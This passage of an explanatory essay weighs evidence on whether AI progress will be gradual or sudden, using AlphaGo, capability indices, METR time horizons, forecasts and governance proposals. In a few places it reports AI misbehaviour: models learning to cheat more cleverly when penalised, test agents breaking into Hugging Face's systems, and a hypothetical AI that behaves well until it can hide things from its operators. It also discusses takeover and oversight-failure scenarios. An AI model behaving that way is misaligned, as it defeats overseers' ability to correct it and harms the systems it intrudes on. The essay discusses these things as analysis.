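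This would put Go at AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Yudkowsky was suspicious of Christiano's first calculation, which measured strength in handicap stones, because people can always look back and search for a scale that makes history seem predictable. Christiano answered that the trend came from a graph published in 2014, before AlphaGo, and that his "stones" were really a unit of Elo.

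The two therefore disagree less about the size of the jump than about what it implies. Christiano thinks AI research as a whole now attracts so much money that no newcomer could surprise its researchers as DeepMind surprised those working on computer Go. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, raises the question of whether Go ability also jumped inside DeepMind. The answer could help settle the disagreement. If ability rose gradually there, the jump in the public record came mostly from the arrival of a new competitor.

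### A single score for language models

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest thing to a long record of general ability in language models. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

In one edition of the index, Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0 fifteen months later, so the best score rose by about 3.3 points a year. Three months after that, in September 2024, o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, scored 135.9. That gain of 5.9 points would have taken about 1.8 years at the earlier rate, so o1-preview was about a year and a half ahead of the trend.

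This is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and the baseline is too short to trust. A later edition from Epoch AI gives GPT-4's score a 90 per cent interval of 120.8 to 130.1. At the bottom of this range, progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been faster, and the jump would shrink to about seven months. At the top, there would have been no progress between those two models, and the jump would be infinite when measured in years of earlier progress.

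Epoch AI used older models to extend the index back to December 2021 and found that scores rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

| Assumed earlier rate | How far ahead of trend o1-preview was |
|---|---|
| 3.3 points a year (March 2023 to June 2024) | 1.5 years |
| 8 points a year (December 2021 to April 2024) | 6 months |
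| 15 points a year (after April 2024) | 2 months |

In September 2024, nobody could have known whether o1-preview had jumped well ahead of a slow trend or was almost on schedule for a faster trend that had already begun.

The faster rate has lasted. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. This resembles the history of jet cars more than that of the atomic bomb, because the new method began slightly ahead and then widened its lead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 version, which had no reasoning training, scored 134.3, less than 2 points below o1-preview. By February 2025 the best model without reasoning training had reached only 137.6, while o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier.

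Epoch AI tested several curves on four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, apparently because of reasoning models. Two separate straight lines fit best. But reasoning models may not be the whole cause, since the estimated break in the index came in April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released.

AI Impacts' threshold also becomes harder to reach as progress speeds up. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would have to exceed 140 points, while the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the leading model in June 2026, was about 36. The absence of a ten-year jump in recent AI is therefore not very reassuring. A model only two years ahead of the current trend would be 28 points above it, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

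### A benchmark that went from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

Scores on individual benchmarks can look much more dramatic than the index. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

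On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that shows a model what is happening in the test, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier game it can still see. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's models alike, while this one used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what its model keeps in view. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent shows how much a model can gain from better tools, but it isn't progress over time, and the higher score isn't comparable with other models' scores on the standard harness.

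Even the scores on the standard harness exaggerate how sudden the change was. People who design a benchmark usually choose tasks that current systems fail, so the first scores are close to the floor, where large differences in ability barely change the score. One way to correct for this is to use the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the score as a fraction, because log-odds have no floor or ceiling.

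| Date in 2026 | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50 per cent | −5.3 |
| July | 30.16 per cent | −0.8 |
| September | 62.7 per cent | 0.5 |

The log-odds rose by about 1.1 a month between March and July and by about 1.0 a month between July and September. On this scale progress was fast but steady, though three points are too few to establish a trend. Without comparable results from before March, nobody can say how many years of earlier progress the rise represents.

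The Epoch Capabilities Index supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6, which set the 0.5 per cent score, has 155.0 points on the index, and Opus 5 has 161.6. At 14 points a year, a 6.6-point gain takes about five and a half months, the same as the time between their releases. Opus 5 did not take the lead on the index, although its ARC-AGI-3 score was sixty times the previous best.

At the other end, a ceiling can make progress seem to stop. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for a long time. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) cites research suggesting that perfect play would have a rating of around 3,600. AlphaZero may have been at 3,500, a rating at which it would have scored 36 per cent against a perfect player. At 50 points a year, ratings could keep rising for only a couple more years, however much better the technology became. A benchmark on which scores go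 quickly from floor to ceiling hides slow progress before the rise and any further progress after it.

### Time horizons and the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

METR's time horizons have no ceiling in principle, because tasks can always be longer. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the 50 per cent horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Several organisations later estimated the doubling time at about four months.

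The largest recent step in this series was to about 12 hours, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That was a little more than one doubling in the ten weeks since Opus 4.5. The jump amounts to about one month of progress beyond the trend if the doubling time is 89 days, and about five months if it is 196 days. By comparison, a ten-year jump at the recent rate would be thirty doublings at once, which would turn 12 hours into more than a million years.

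METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks can't measure them properly. If an agent succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks, its horizon, the task length at which METR's fitted curve crosses 50 per cent, lies beyond the data. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5. An agent that completes six out of ten of them would have a horizon of about 28 hours. One more success, even by luck, would raise that to about 52 hours and could look like a huge advance.

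This is the main difficulty in deciding whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the trend. METR evaluated an early version of this Anthropic model in March 2026 and estimated that its horizon was "at least 16 hours". With a doubling time of four months, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to almost exactly 16 hours by late March, so the result is consistent with steady progress. But 16 hours is only a lower bound. The result is also consistent with a horizon of 40 hours, which would put the model about five months ahead of the trend.

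The best evidence of a break from trend comes from hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that results on its cyber tasks had risen above their earlier trend. Companies train their models heavily on related work such as programming, so hacking ability could have risen above its trend without other abilities doing the same. The rise matters a great deal to people who defend computer networks, but it is weak evidence of a jump in general intelligence.

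The broader measures show no clear break in those months. The Epoch Capabilities Index does not include Mythos Preview, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on it in June 2026. A line that starts at o1-mini, a smaller model released with o1-preview, and rises by 14 points a year reaches 161.0 that month, which puts Fable 5 a little over a month ahead. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argues that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. A model could still have broken the trend on abilities that none of these measures capture, but so far the claim that one did depends mainly on cyber tasks.

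### The end of 2026

Data from the last months of 2026 are harder to compare with earlier data because on 4 November Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Globaia, a website that collects AI statistics, lists the best model at 174, but it lists GPT-4 at only 122, several points below GPT-4's score in the older editions. Comparing 174 with an older score for the previous leader could therefore show a jump that came partly from the change of scale. In Globaia's figures, the highest score has passed from one company to another twelve times since GPT-4, which suggests that no company has made an advance large enough to keep the others behind for long.

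Globaia also cites a METR report of 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled. Even if that is right, the change is a steeper slope, not a discontinuity. If the whole frontier sped up from 14 to 28 points a year, it would be half a year ahead of the old trend after six months without any single model standing out.

Inputs have also grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. As with AlphaGo, some of the progress came from spending far more, so the trend could slow if spending grew more slowly.

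In November, Epoch AI also tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

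## What jumps would mean for fast and slow takeoff

AI could cross a threshold, speed up AI research, do both, or do neither. How much warning people get, and how long they have to act on it, depends on which of these happens.

### Thresholds with and without a loop

An example with invented numbers shows how a self-improvement loop and a threshold combine. Suppose AI has to double in ability twelve times to go from weak to very strong, and the first doubling takes a year. Without a loop, every later doubling also takes a year, while with one, each takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. If there is a threshold, AI reaches it after three doublings and gains the next six all at once.

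| Mechanisms | Likely warning signs | Time from weak to very strong AI | Time left after six doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Test scores, sales and effects on jobs rise for many years | 12 years | 6 years |
| Loop only | AI does more and more AI research, and equal gains take less and less time | 4.7 years | 1 year |
| Threshold only | Perhaps none before the jump, except inside a laboratory | 6 years | 3 years |
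| Both | AI does more AI research beforehand, but nothing shows that a jump is close | 2.8 years | 4 months |

In the two cases with a threshold, the sixth doubling is part of the jump, so the last column counts from just after the jump.

A loop without a threshold gives people plenty of warning, but if they wait until AI is halfway to being very strong, about four-fifths of the time is gone. A jump from a threshold alone would surprise them more, but they would then have three years to respond. They might have much longer, because the jump could end well short of very strong AI.

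Davidson's 2023 model and the *AI 2027* scenario both describe a feedback loop without a threshold. Byrnes expects something closer to a threshold, because he thinks a brain-like method will need almost no further research once it does anything impressive.

The self-improvement loop could also have its own threshold. The 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that self-improvement causes a discontinuity only if it goes suddenly from impossible to possible. Some systems might make a few improvements to their successors and then find no more, while slightly better systems could keep going. Scott Alexander doubts this in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems, so someone can be able enough to do two-thirds of the research but not all of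 it.

Even a smooth loop could look like a jump to outsiders. A reader of the 2020 essay noted that how strange the world gets beforehand depends on which jobs AI learns first, for example whether an AI teacher is easier to build than an AI researcher. Developers may use a promising system for their own research before they try to sell it, because they already know the field and don't need to design or market a product.

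### The world before very strong AI

Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", but it is slow only compared with a takeoff that takes days or months. He expected AI that could make the economy grow 50 per cent a year to come before AI that could make it grow 100 per cent a year, and he put the gap at "years rather than months or decades". At 50 per cent growth, output doubles in less than two years.

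According to the 2020 essay, Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that AI would improve extremely quickly once it is better than people at everything relevant. Christiano said in an interview that people working on AI safety roughly agreed about this and mainly disagreed about what happens earlier. He expects the world to have changed a great deal by the time AI reaches that point, while Yudkowsky thinks it may look fairly ordinary until shortly before the end.

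The philosopher Will MacAskill worried that the newer arguments for AI risk, which assume gradual progress, shared little with the older ones except their conclusion. The essay replies that the older argument describes what would happen if someone introduced a superhuman AI into a world with no other AI. Christiano can accept that and still deny that superhuman AI will arrive in such a world.

A slow takeoff could also bring human-level AI sooner, so people who expect one don't necessarily expect a longer wait. In the invented example, suppose AI reaches human level after nine doublings. If the loop starts only then, getting there takes nine years. If weaker AI has been speeding up research from the start, it takes 4.3 years.

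The remaining disagreement is about how useful an incomplete mind would be. The essay borrows computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of abilities that AI still needed, including understanding language, learning cumulatively and managing its own mental activity. Christiano would expect an AI with most of these abilities but mediocre at the last one to be fairly capable, while Yudkowsky's institute would expect it to be much less capable. Language models have since given Christiano's view some support, because they became useful while still poor at planning long projects. But that doesn't show how much AI would gain from the last missing ability.

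### Positions in late 2026

In 2021, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He sounds much more alarmed in his November 2026 lectures (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), where he predicts much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He thinks an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50%, and he wants developers to slow down now.

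Christiano still expects the acceleration to come from AI that does more and more research, not from a threshold that nobody saw coming, so he has not adopted Yudkowsky's view of how AI improves. But his forecast fits awkwardly with his old test. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so if AI's abilities surge in 2027 and output follows quickly, the takeoff will count as fast under that test. If output responds slowly, the takeoff could still count as slow, long after the most dangerous period had begun.

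The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has also brought its forecast forward. Its 2025 scenario, which *When Decades Become Days* summarises, reaches superintelligence in November 2027. By then, a single copy of the leading AI has a lead over the best human genius at AI research that is twice that genius's lead over a typical scientist at a leading laboratory. The project shortened its timelines again after METR's November 2026 report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change, but he thinks AI that can fully automate AI research has less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, which is lower than the project's estimate. He thinks many people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace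 of development. But he worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, when it is only a possibility.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that the result of building superintelligence with present methods is predictable, even though the path and the date are not. They want governments to halt its development worldwide. Their case for a halt therefore doesn't depend on a particular speed of takeoff, though they still think a gap could open between AI and humans like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

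In September 2026, researchers from competing companies and universities jointly warned of a self-improvement loop in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They include Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that AI research now depends on only a few thousand people, and that automating it could add the equivalent of millions more. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports their estimate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing held it back. The researchers say that an intelligence explosion has not begun, but that the newest systems are probably approaching the point where it could. The possible obstacles they name include shortages of data and computing power, and training runs that take three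 months or more.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues found. This difference suggests that the answer still depends heavily on the choice of model. Naam still expects very rapid progress and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

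Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Sarma and colleagues explain that people with this view doubt that factories, offices, regulators and voters can adapt quickly, but can accept that AI will soon become very capable. The argument is strong for economic growth but weaker for a loop of AI improving AI inside a company, which doesn't need customers, or for hacking, which doesn't need the victim's consent.

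### What past forecasts tell us

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to name a prediction on which they disagreed. Alexander explains that this is because both expect steady growth, though Yudkowsky expects it only "until we suddenly die".

They eventually found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2021, Christiano gave AI a less than 8 per cent chance of being able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental models had solved five of that year's six problems. Each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. The contest's markers graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI arranged its own grading.

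Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result doesn't settle much. He gave the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's general view a one-in-three chance should raise that to one in two, and only if the two forecasts followed from the two general views. They may not have, because the question was when AI would reach a certain level in mathematics, and someone who expected smooth but faster progress would also have given the outcome a high probability.

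In July 2024, two DeepMind systems working together scored 28 points at the contest, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. A slightly worse version therefore appeared a year before the one that won gold, as Christiano's view predicts. Both men underestimated the speed of progress, in that each thought a gold medal less likely than not, and Christiano underestimated it more.

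Christiano predicted the years before superhuman AI better than Yudkowsky did. In the 2021 debate, Christiano described a world that invested hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars in AI. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical, because he expected regulation to keep the most profitable uses off the market. By 2025, when AI was still not superhuman at everything, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Sarma and colleagues, and hundreds of millions of people were using language models.

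This is better evidence about investment than about jumps. Christiano argued that heavy investment would fill the gaps that had let AlphaGo leap ahead of its rivals, and broad AI ability has not made any large jump since then, which fits his argument. But Yudkowsky never said that AI would stay obscure until the last moment. He said that economic output would stay near its trend while AI ability grew, and output has stayed near its trend so far.

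### Would tests on weaker AI still apply?

Developers learn how to make AI safe mostly by testing the systems they already have. If the next system is only slightly more capable, what they learn will probably apply to it. They can also use one AI to check the next. If an AI can reliably supervise a successor up to twice as capable as itself, a chain of ten successors, each twice as capable as the last, would reach about a thousand times the original ability with a competent supervisor at each stage. In the invented example, however, ability jumps 64-fold at once, so no competent supervisor is available for the new system.

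*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* concludes that a large jump would defeat any method in which weaker AI supervises stronger AI, while a very fast takeoff without a jump might not. One reader went further, saying that whether AI jumps matters far more for technical research than how many years takeoff takes. This seems right as long as developers stop to check that the supervision is working. If ten generations of AI pass in ten weeks, they may be unable to tell whether any of the supervisors failed.

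Smooth progress doesn't guarantee that tests on a weaker AI will predict how a stronger one behaves, either. An AI that behaves well only until it can hide everything from its operators, like the one Yudkowsky imagined, could improve steadily and still change its behaviour all at once. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in their book that people can only test an AI before it is able to overpower them, but the tests have to predict what it will do afterwards, and a mistake then can't be corrected.

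Recent experience offers some support to each side. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover, but without treating people as obstacles or aiming to take over completely. Gradual progress should produce early failures like this one. They are useful only if someone finds a remedy that also works on stronger systems, and Christiano thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the existing remedies.

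### Could one developer get decisively ahead?

A developer that crossed a threshold alone could gain more in a month than its rivals had gained in years. The 2020 essay treats a takeover by a single AI as more or less certain in this case. That seems too strong, because rivals might copy the idea quickly, or the jump might not be large enough to give the AI overwhelming ability. But a jump clearly makes a large lead more likely.

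A feedback loop can produce a large lead without any jump. A rival published a model comparable to o1 about four months after o1 appeared in 2024. If progress were ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old rate. The essay quotes a scenario in which the leading companies stop publishing but keep learning from public research. The best of them starts a year ahead and loses half its lead to spying and leaks. By then, progress is so fast that the remaining six months bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years did during the Industrial Revolution.

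The computer scientist Yann LeCun, by contrast, argues that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed this claim along with other arguments about AI from a popular interview podcast. It found that optimists and pessimists about human extinction disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures, and much less about values.

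LeCun's claim describes the past few years well, but it depends on companies releasing their models and publishing at least some of their methods, and on staff moving between companies. A company whose best AI was speeding up its research would have a strong reason to keep that AI to itself. Rivals would also have to copy faster as research sped up, and with weaker AI they might not manage that.

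The speed of takeoff therefore affects who holds power. Alexander notes that in a fast takeoff, whoever builds the first very strong AI could control everything that follows, and might handle it well without having to persuade any government. In a slow one, many companies and states compete, so there are more chances to influence events but nobody is in charge. If a feedback loop then widens the leader's advantage, even a slow takeoff could leave only one competitor.

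### How much time governments have

If progress does become ten times faster over 18 months, most of it will come near the end. If the pace rises by the same percentage every month, AI will make about as much progress in the first six months as it would have made in nine months at the old rate. The next six months will bring about 19 months' worth, and the last six about 42. A government that took 18 months to pass a law would be regulating AI almost six years more advanced than when it started. Forethought adds that improvements in software alone could outpace society's preparations, because they don't require building more chips.

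Chan and his co-authors want governments to know what is going on inside the leading AI companies before this happens. Auditors would work in the companies, which would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing and how they divide their research spending. They also suggest a limit on how fast AI's abilities can improve, secure and isolated research networks, and agreements between countries to slow down together. Exame reports their warning that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

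These proposals would work better for a loop than for a threshold. The share of research that AI does should rise before a loop takes off, but it might give no warning of a jump that comes from finding a missing idea or from an abrupt change in training. A speed limit also can't prevent a jump that the developer doesn't expect. Isolated networks and emergency plans would help in both cases if they were ready beforehand.

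Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on events that would make governments revise their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for the second rose by about 25 percentage points in the five or six months to August 2026. At that rate, it would pass 50 per cent early in 2027. Anthropic counts work that AI leads under human supervision, so its figure may not match the event Sarma and colleagues had in mind, but governments have little time left to decide how they would respond.

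Mowshowitz warns against betting on a single date. He considers a plan inadequate if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

### Why a slow takeoff could also be dangerous

Raemon, a commenter whom Alexander quotes, finds a slow takeoff potentially more frightening than a sudden one, even though people can see it coming and learn from their mistakes. Anyone who plans for a sudden takeoff can at least assume that the world will look roughly the same when it happens. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI keeps changing the world, so a plan may be obsolete before anyone can carry it out. Fairly simple AI systems could also cause a catastrophe before superintelligence exists, and people who prevented that would still have to deal with superintelligence later.

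Christiano's own account of failure needs no sudden event. AI systems take over more and more decisions and pursue measurable targets, such as profit or reported satisfaction, that are not quite what people want. The systems are so useful that a company that stopped using them would lose to its competitors, and a country might fear the same. By the time the harm was obvious, people might no longer have enough control to reverse it.

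People could also misuse the extra time that a slower takeoff gives them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI drove a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another, on issues such as new weapons of mass destruction and the moral status of digital minds. A ruler could also use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every government has needed until now. All of this could happen with AI still under human control, and a takeoff of several years leaves more time for these things to happen than one of several days.
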